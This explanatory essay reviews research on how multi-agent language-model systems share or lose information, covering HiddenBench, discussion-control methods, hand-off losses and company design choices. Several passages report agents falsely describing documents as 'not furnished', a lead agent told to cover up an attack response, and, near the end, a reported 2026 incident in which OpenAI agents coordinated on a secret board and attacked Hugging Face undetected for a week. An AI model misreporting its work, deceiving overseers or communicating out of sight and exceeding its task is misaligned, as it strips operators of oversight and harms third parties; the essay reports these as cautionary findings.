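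Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. The GPT-5 models did well when they had all the facts, but did little better than smaller models such as GPT-4.1 Mini when the facts were divided among agents. In the transcripts, agents running the best models noticed when a fact was new to them ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. Agents running weaker models tended to agree on a town before sharing their private facts.

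For comparison, the researchers recruited 96 people online, in groups of four, to discuss the three handwritten tasks in a 15-minute text chat. Each person earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group chose correctly.

| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 per cent | 38.5 per cent | 60.4 per cent |
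| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 per cent | 23.3 per cent | 73.3 per cent |

GPT-4.1 agents were better than the people at using a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one through discussion. Discussion closed about 54 per cent of the performance gap between divided and complete facts for the people, and about 31 per cent for the agents. The comparison covered only three tasks, too few to support a general conclusion about people and machines, and the agents were limited to two sentences per message.

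### Where the discussions failed

An agent could fail because nobody stated the facts it needed, or because it received them and drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these causes, Li and his co-authors changed the discussion in three ways on 18 of the tasks.

| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 per cent | 17.3 per cent |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have said after each round | 24.1 per cent | 71.3 per cent |
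| Agents exchange facts for two rounds, then decide | 80.0 per cent | 72.7 per cent |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6 per cent | 98.2 per cent |

Both models almost always chose correctly once every fact was in the discussion. Li and his co-authors concluded that agents can reason well about stated facts, and that they go wrong mainly by failing to get facts into the discussion.

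This conclusion is less general than it sounds, because most of the tasks were kept only because GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts. It is therefore not surprising that GPT-4.1 solved them once the agents had disclosed everything. The experiment is good evidence about why agents fail on these tasks, but it doesn't show that agents can usually work out the answer from a full set of facts when the evidence is more ambiguous.

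The exchange-then-decide procedure is more practical than full disclosure, because real agents may hold far too much information to share all of it. In each of the first two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Agents are not told that their information differs. The procedure resembles exchanging facts before preferences, which also helped human groups.

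The benefit is probably smaller than the rise from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent, because GPT-4.1 did unusually badly in the ordinary discussions of these 18 tasks. Across all 58 four-agent tasks in HiddenBench, it scored 32.1 per cent after discussion, and 80 per cent is still a large improvement on that for such a simple change.

### Longer discussions, instructions and dissent

Li and his co-authors tried several other remedies, mostly with GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks. Accuracy rose from 11 per cent after five rounds of discussion to 23 per cent after 15, then fell to 13 per cent after 20. They suggest, plausibly, that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error for 15 and 20 rounds overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. The results show only that longer discussion did not solve the problem.

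Telling agents to be cooperative made little difference. Accuracy rose to 37 per cent when agents were told that they had different information, and to 47 per cent when they were told to share everything. Both figures were well below the 73 per cent that GPT-4.1 achieved with all the facts. The usual limit of one or two sentences may have made it harder to share everything, since an agent in the evacuation task has eight facts.

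The effect of dissent depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent when one of the four agents was told to oppose the others, but fell to 34 per cent with two opponents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on these three tasks fell from 89 per cent with no opponents to 31 per cent with one. Staged disagreement had also produced mixed results in human groups. A company that adds a devil's advocate to its agents without testing the change could easily make their decisions worse.

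### Do larger groups do worse?

Li and his co-authors report that the failures get worse as groups grow. They tested GPT-4.1 in groups of three to seven agents, with new tasks for the groups of five or more.

| Agents | Tasks | Accuracy after discussion | Gain from discussion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 51.4 per cent | 34.8 |
| 4 | 58 | 32.1 per cent | 25.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 18.0 per cent | 6.4 |
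| 6 | 5 | 28.3 per cent | 19.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.3 per cent | 0.6 |

The gain from discussion declined unevenly as groups grew. Groups of six gained three times as much as groups of five, while groups of seven gained almost nothing. Each of the three largest group sizes had only five tasks, so one unusually easy task could raise a size's average by almost 20 points. The tasks also differed between sizes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more agents from that of harder tasks.

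The larger groups also needed more private facts, because the instructions for generating tasks required one for each agent and made every one necessary to identify the answer. If each private fact has an 80 per cent chance of being shared, independently of the others, three agents will share all their facts 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). Seven agents will do so only 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷), even though each agent is just as likely to share its fact.

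The results are therefore weak evidence that adding agents is harmful in itself. A better test would divide the same facts among groups of different sizes. The results still give some reason to worry about organizations that add an agent for each new source of information, because the agents and the separate facts then both increase in number.

### What newer models do

The models in Li's study date from 2025, and their scores are not the limit of what current systems can do. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) reran HiddenBench with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off. After two rounds of discussion, the groups' majority vote was correct 24.6 per cent of the time, although the model scored 89.7 per cent when it had all the facts.

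A fresh copy of the model chose correctly 35.9 per cent of the time when it saw only the question and the options, but only 25.6 per cent of the time when it could also read the transcript of the discussion. A text search found that agents had stated their private facts in full in only 1.7 per cent of cases. The search would have missed many paraphrases, so the true share was probably higher, but the low scores suggest that the agents never mentioned most of the decisive evidence.

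In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They told the agents that each of them held private information. In each round, an agent gave a public answer and could reveal one of its private facts. Discussion in this format brought large gains on HiddenBench, so the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the conversation.

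Mansuri and his co-authors wanted to know when a correct minority can persuade a group that is mostly wrong. They asked each agent for its public answer and then, in a separate request, for an answer they said nobody else would see. From these answers they estimated three rates:

- c, the chance that an agent states the majority's answer when its own previous answer was different;
- a, the chance that an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private;
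- γ (gamma), the net rate at which agents move to the right answer after seeing disagreement.

When almost everyone is wrong, the model predicts that each round multiplies the correct minority by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if c, the proportion of the time that agents go along with the majority, is below γ/(γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16 per cent a round when c is 0.4 and shrinks by 17 per cent a round when c is 0.7.

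Discussion helped less when c was further above its threshold, as the model predicts, on both HiddenBench and a test of medical diagnosis. The pattern was unclear on a third test. When the researchers replaced every agent's public answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. But the model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it leaves out newly shared facts, which a group with a hidden profile needs.

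The researchers call c the "withholding rate", but in the models that reason before answering, most of the cases they counted were closer to persuasion than concealment, because the agent's private answer had also moved to the majority and the visible evidence supported the change. These models did, however, tend to share facts that supported their own answers and hold back facts that pointed to the right one. The older GPT-4o Mini shared more of the decisive evidence but used it less well.

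Mansuri and his co-authors tested six reasoning models on a hiring task they wrote. All six gained more from discussion when reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, so a stronger model may not be better at sharing information. Most of the newer models in these tests were small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Controlling who speaks and when to stop

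Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a program that manages a discussion without taking part in it. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how long they have talked and whether the last message added a useful fact or repeated old ones. It also checks for premature agreement, which it defines as more than 70 per cent average confidence in one option early in the discussion, with little new evidence in the last message.

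The program then decides what to ask for next. In the simplest version, it follows fixed rules:

1. If the group is confident but recent evidence is weak, ask an agent to test the leading option.
2. If the agents disagree strongly, ask one of them to explain its view.
3. If the discussion has become repetitive, ask for a new fact.
4. Otherwise, ask an agent that has said little to contribute evidence.

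The first two requests go to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. After a minimum number of rounds, the program ends the discussion if one option has strong support, disagreement is low and the agreement does not look premature. The agents then vote, and their stated confidence breaks ties.

Consilience also checks each choice before acting on it. It tries out every possible request from the same point in the discussion and scores each result. If the chosen request scores worse than the best alternative by more than a set limit, the program replaces it. Babu and his co-authors set the limit from earlier discussions so that the program's first choice will fall within it with a known probability. They acknowledge that this guarantee covers only the next step, judged by the program's own score, and does not make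 the final answer more likely to be right.

The results below are averages across 12 models for the best version of Consilience on each test.

| Test | Ordinary discussion | Consilience | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | 26 per cent | 83 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Planning a group trip | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 37 per cent |

On HiddenBench, the fixed rules did better on average than a trained controller or a language model choosing the requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, scored 43 per cent in ordinary discussion and 100 per cent under the rules, slightly above the 95 per cent it scored when given all the facts. The smallest model reached only 29 per cent under the same rules, so the rules could not make up for agents' poor reasoning.

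Some of the improvement probably came from Consilience's instructions to the agents rather than its control of the discussion. Babu and colleagues told each agent which facts only it could see and asked it to share relevant evidence. The standard HiddenBench instructions do neither. Li's results with GPT-4.1 suggest that such instructions alone help a good deal.

Removing the request to quiet agents lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, and removing the request for new facts lowered it by 3.8 points. Choosing the speaker carefully was only slightly better than having agents take turns. The statistical check added little, since the fixed rules averaged about 82 per cent across the same models without it.

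Stopping too early did more damage. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the program picked at random among the requests that had passed its check. Groups talked for about nine and a half rounds and chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. With a version that could call an early vote, they averaged about five and a half rounds and chose correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

In the trip-planning test, agents needed to do more than state their facts. Each traveller had several preferences of different strengths, and the right plan was the one with the highest total score. Single agents given every fact did worse than groups in ordinary discussion. The agents had to weigh many small considerations against one another, whereas in HiddenBench a few private facts usually rule out the wrong options. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in computing tasks, where agents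 found suitable ways to pass messages but still failed to turn the messages into correct answers.

### What agents should tell one another

An agent can report its conclusion accurately and still leave out what the others need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of an order for an electrical connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that the delivery matches the order. To find out whether it does, they need to share what they know about the types, because exchanging their estimates gives them no new information.

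Chu and Shen tested this with orders that also specified a capacity and a temperature. When agents reported only probabilities, a program that combined these using a standard statistical formula was right in 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the specifications was right in all 60. Separate ratings for mortgage slices had a similar weakness.

Asking a question first can help when there is too much to send. In another test, one agent had an error code and another had the manual that explained what to do about it, but their messages had to be very short. When the agent with the manual didn't know the code and sent as many entries as would fit, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent sent the code first, all 100 were right. This advantage disappeared when the researchers compressed the manual enough to send all of it. A small Google model didn't benefit from asking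 first, because it left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

Even if agents state everything they know, someone may have to summarize the discussion for the decision-maker. Imel and colleagues studied this with 60 imaginary decisions, such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. One supplier had passed every electrical safety inspection but had taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentioned only the inspections would be accurate and relevant, but it would still mislead the decision-maker.

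The researchers compared summaries that favoured facts only one agent mentioned with summaries that favoured whatever came up first, which was mostly what everyone knew. With two small models, favouring rare facts led to the right choice in at least 90 per cent of cases when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, that rate fell to between 18 and 40 per cent, while favouring early facts succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Averaged over every way of dividing the facts, favouring rare facts was no better than choosing at random.

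HiddenBench has no tasks in which the private facts mislead. One of the small models scored 91 per cent on the benchmark when it saw only the private facts and 6 per cent when it saw only the shared ones. A developer could therefore get high scores by teaching agents to distrust shared facts, but those agents would do badly in ordinary work, where widely known facts are often correct.

The agents' names also influenced the decision. Each line of the notes began with the names of the agents that had stated the fact. In the arrangement that resembles a classic hidden profile, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73 per cent of the time with the names and 97 per cent without them, although the facts were the same. The model gave extra weight to facts that several agents had repeated, much as people do, even though the agents repeated them only because the researchers had given all four the same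 sentence.

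## What happens as more of an organization's work passes between AI agents

In HiddenBench, each agent holds about eight facts, but in the systems companies now use for research and programming, one agent may read the equivalent of a hundred pages and pass on two or three. Like the large organizations Vaughan described, these systems divide the work, give each worker a partial view and rely on summaries.

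### How a lead agent divides a task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a common design in which a lead agent plans the work and delegates parts of it to subagents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that subagents search in parallel, each with its own context window, and then condense the most important material for the lead. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's guidance, a subagent may typically use tens of thousands of tokens, the pieces of words in which models process text, and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

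Suppose a scooter maker's safety manager asks such a system whether a supplier's battery is safe.

1. The lead agent gives one subagent the supplier's test reports and another the customer complaints. The manager is asking because a rival's scooters caught fire in a heatwave, but the lead leaves this reason out of its instructions.
2. The first subagent reads 40 test reports and answers that every battery passed, though two reports were partly illegible. It doesn't mention that all the tests took place at 20°C.
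3. The second subagent finds six complaints about swollen batteries among 5,000 customers and answers that problems are rare. It doesn't mention that all six came from places with very hot weather.
4. The lead agent tells the manager that the evidence supports using the battery. It drops the doubt about the illegible reports. It can't connect the swelling with the untested heat, because neither summary mentioned temperature.

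Both subagents reported accurately, and the temperatures are still in the files, but neither the lead agent nor the manager has a reason to look for them. If the lead had passed on the reason for the question, the subagents would probably have mentioned the heat.

Losses can also build up over several hand-offs. Suppose each fact has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hand-off, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. After four hand-offs, about 66 per cent of the facts remain (0.9⁴). If a conclusion depends on three separate facts, the chance that all three arrive is about 28 per cent.

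The 90 per cent is only an illustration, and the losses at each hand-off may not be independent. Agents that run on the same model may summarize in similar ways and drop the same kinds of detail. In the extreme case, later hand-offs would lose nothing more after the first, and 90 per cent would still get through. But the missing tenth would not be random and might consist mostly of qualifications, such as the temperature of a test. An agent that can reopen the original files avoids much of this loss if it knows something is missing.

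### Anthropic and Cognition on sharing context

In 2025 Anthropic and Cognition, the maker of the programming agent Devin, appeared to disagree about whether multi-agent systems were a good idea. Anthropic found that they excel at tasks that split into parallel searches or involve more information than one context window can hold. But it considered them a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. It gave the example of programming, where most tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

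*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with the company's co-founder Walden Yan, compares dividing a task between agents to a game of telephone. In its example, one agent draws the scenery for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and another programs the bird. Each has to settle questions of style that its instructions left open, and the two may choose differently. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes Cognition's two principles. The first is that agents should share their full working records, not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", which can conflict.

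Ten months later, Cognition announced that it was using several agents for "a few specific flows" in Devin. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) summarizes the company's new rule as allowing extra agents to research or review, as long as only one writes. The rule is close to Anthropic's position. It prevents two agents from making conflicting decisions about the product, but the writing agent still relies on what the research agents include in their reports.

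Sharing full records works only until the system gets too large. If each agent uses 40,000 tokens, a context window of one million tokens can hold the records of 25 agents. A larger system has to summarize the records or select from them.

### What goes wrong in multi-agent systems

Anthropic and Cognition were describing their own products. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks, which often had little advantage over single agents. They worked with six expert annotators to identify 14 kinds of failure, then used a language model to label 1,642 transcripts by kind of failure.

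About 44 per cent of the failures came from the system's design, 32 per cent from misalignment between agents and 24 per cent from poor checking of the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links these categories to three places where someone could add a check: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs, and the test of whether the job is finished.

Only 0.85 per cent of the failures were cases of an agent withholding information, but the method probably undercounts problems of divided knowledge. A reader can see a repeated step in a transcript, but can spot a withheld fact only by noticing that one agent had something another needed. HiddenBench handed out the facts itself, so its researchers knew which ones were missing. The transcripts behind the 0.85 per cent figure also came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

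Later work suggests that many failures have other causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the 14 kinds of failure with problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain software. About 63 per cent of the reported problems were of types not on the earlier list. This figure is rough, since for a random sample of 50 reports the same method gave 66 per cent, while reading each report gave 78 per cent. These problems arose as people built, connected and maintained the systems, so many may have little to do with what agents tell one another.

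Studies of failed runs also miss errors in runs that appear to succeed. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal, and that language models judging the failures sometimes disagreed. *MASIF* (2026) therefore examines both successful and failed runs for errors that did not decide the outcome, although the same errors could matter more in the next run.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways in which doubts disappeared when agents had to estimate probabilities. In one setup, agents criticized one another's views until a correct minority opinion was lost. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones stated a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Something similar happened at NASA in February 1985, when a briefing on the booster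 seals reached headquarters with its conclusion intact but without the concern about cold.

### When one agent holds what another needs

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs of 488 simulated tasks. Each agent represented a different person or organization and kept its documents on its own isolated system. A lead agent could look up the others in a directory and message them before submitting the finished work.

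In the legal tasks, the agents had no conflicting interests, but the lead agent often didn't contact the others. Whether it contacted them depended mainly on whether the task description named the documents they held. In 46 runs led by OpenAI's Codex agent, the lead sent no messages and never mentioned the agents in its directory.

Some leads then described documents as missing when they had never asked for them. One wrote in a zoning report that excerpts from the town's ordinance "were not furnished", although the only other agent in the task had them. A client reading the report would reasonably believe that nobody had the excerpts. The report still scored 91 per cent, because the grade depended on the contents of the finished document and not on how the lead had searched for information.

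Asking for information did not always solve the problem. In a sales task, the coordinator asked a legal specialist about a discount, and the specialist approved it with conditions, including a 7 per cent renewal cap. The coordinator never passed the approval on to the agent that kept the customer's record, so the record lacked the conditions.

Agents were also wrong about what they could do. In one task, only one agent could reach the web. The system blocked that agent's built-in browsing tool, so the agent told a colleague it had no web access and never tried the command line. In another run, an agent in the same position used the command line and found the answer.

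Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They relied partly on automated labelling, which may have missed some cases, and they present their results as evidence of which failures occur, not how often. A few agents did better. One lead agent stated in its submission which agent each document came from, so a reader who doubted a point would know where to check it.

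### What happens when a system gets more agents

Larger groups in HiddenBench mostly gained less from discussion, possibly because their tasks were harder. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing 260 combinations of model, task and design, each with the same tools, instructions and total computing power.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, agents working under a lead did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent design did at least 39 per cent worse, and agents working in isolation did 70 per cent worse. If a single agent solved 40 problems in 100 on each task, the agents under a lead would solve about 72 and the isolated agents 12. Adding agents also tended to lower performance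 on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a "coordination tax", which arises because agents have to compress what they know into messages. By their measure, agents that worked in isolation amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work before combining it.

Equal computing power makes the comparison fair but gives each member of a team less than an agent working alone, and an organization could spend more on the team. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it identified the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. Their results are therefore more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how well it will work.

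Other studies have found drawbacks to larger teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and that larger teams were less efficient. Token use doesn't measure how much the agents missed. In the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, leads in larger teams were more likely to submit their work before hearing back from everyone they had asked. Teams of four agents also scored lower than teams of two in contract negotiations.

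*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests learning from how firms grow and asking whether the benefits of adding another agent outweigh the drawbacks. The systems in these controlled studies were small. Their results are good evidence that adding agents does not automatically help, but any conclusion about a company with a million agents is an extrapolation.

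### Would an all-AI company still have divided knowledge?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* that a company run entirely by future AI systems could largely escape structural secrecy. A human chief executive such as Google's Sundar Pichai gets filtered reports and dashboards, and can't absorb the details of every product and decision. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the company could afford. The copies could review every change to the company's software and answer every customer, and a central copy could absorb what they learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

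Patel is only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Part of the argument is already credible, because language models read much faster than people. An executive who never reaches page 30 of a report could have a model read all forty of the week's reports, although the model would still have to pick out the detail that mattered.

It is less clear that copies could merge everything they learned. Patel suggests that they might use written summaries, exchange the internal representations models use to process information, or change the central model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. Today's systems already use summaries, with the losses described above. Patel adds in a footnote that it may be better for agents to keep communicating in discrete symbols, because this forces them to compress information into useful insights. But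 this compression can still remove a detail that becomes important later.

*Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms*, an essay on how AI agents could change the size of firms, says that averaging the weights of separately trained copies often preserves much of their combined performance. A company could do this regularly to give a "CEO agent" the knowledge of every department. This is encouraging evidence that copies can share skills. However, it does not show that the average would keep an observation that only one copy had made, such as a swollen battery in a hot town, and finding a fault can depend on such an observation.

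The essay also gives reasons to expect knowledge to stay divided. The information relevant to a problem is often far longer than a million tokens, and experts find some of what they know very hard to put into words. Companies would probably restrict each department's agents to that department's information, and the essay considers these "information silos" highly useful. A hospital, for instance, should not let the agent that orders its supplies read psychiatric notes.

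Knowledge is harder to share between agents that have different owners. *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* argues that security and privacy would prevent firms from combining their agents' knowledge. It reports that most companies did not use Anthropic's Fable model, even though it was more capable, because Anthropic would have kept their data for 30 days. Better communication inside each company would not have given BP the results of Halliburton's cement tests, or given mortgage investors the loan reviews that banks kept to themselves.

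*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven factors that make groups of agents risky. One is information asymmetry, in which one agent knows something another does not. Another is the network that connects the agents, because errors can spread through it and similar agents can fail in the same way.

The second danger applies especially to Patel's company of copies. Three copies with identical blind spots would catch no more faults than one. Copies might also dismiss the same small anomaly wherever it appeared, much like ten units that each stay below a reporting threshold. Real copies' blind spots would overlap less, since each copy would have different instructions and information. Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap further, but those models could not merge their weights as easily.

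### People who depend on agents' reports

Even if Patel's company shared knowledge perfectly internally, people outside it would still know little. He expects its AI managers to know everything and its shareholders to know "roughly nothing". Any manager, safety officer or regulator who learns about agents' work mainly from the agents would be in a similar position to the shareholders, with the same dependence on others for information that weakened NASA's reviews.

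The volume of work can make this dependence hard to avoid. Suppose an engineer needs half an hour to read the code that a project produces in a day. If agents produce 40 times as much, reading it all would take 20 hours. The engineer would have to choose what to read closely or have another model read the code.

Having a model check the work makes an organization more dependent on AI. If a company used its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its research AI had led, it would depend partly on AI even to measure that dependence.

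Supervisors also need to know which tasks failed, which is hard if a faulty run looks finished. The studies above examined agents' work, not the people who rely on it, so they do not show how often managers miss a serious problem because they trust an agent's report.

One of the security exercises by Shekkizhar and colleagues shows how a report can mislead someone who reads only part of it. A lead agent with private instructions to cover something up isolated the wrong computer during a simulated attack. Another agent objected and named the right computer in its written account, but still entered the wrong one in the form's field for the isolated computer. A manager who saw only that field would not have known about the disagreement. The deception began as individual secrecy, but it could have reached the manager through an honest agent's form.

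Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider must check the system's logs to distinguish a false "not provided" from deliberate deception. These logs can give investigators a more complete record than they usually have of a human organization, but people can learn of a danger from them only if someone reads them in time.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the delay. The company was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI took a week to realize its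 own agents were responsible.

These agents pooled information on a far larger scale than the groups in HiddenBench, while the company running them did not know what they were doing. That may be partly because knowledge was scattered among the staff, but it may also be because the agents communicated through unauthorized channels, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports. OpenAI's technical report also lists two earlier signs, unexpected communication by agents in May and an outage caused by agents in early July. Both may have seemed less alarming at the time than they do now. An outside team from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days reconstructing how the group had formed and spread.
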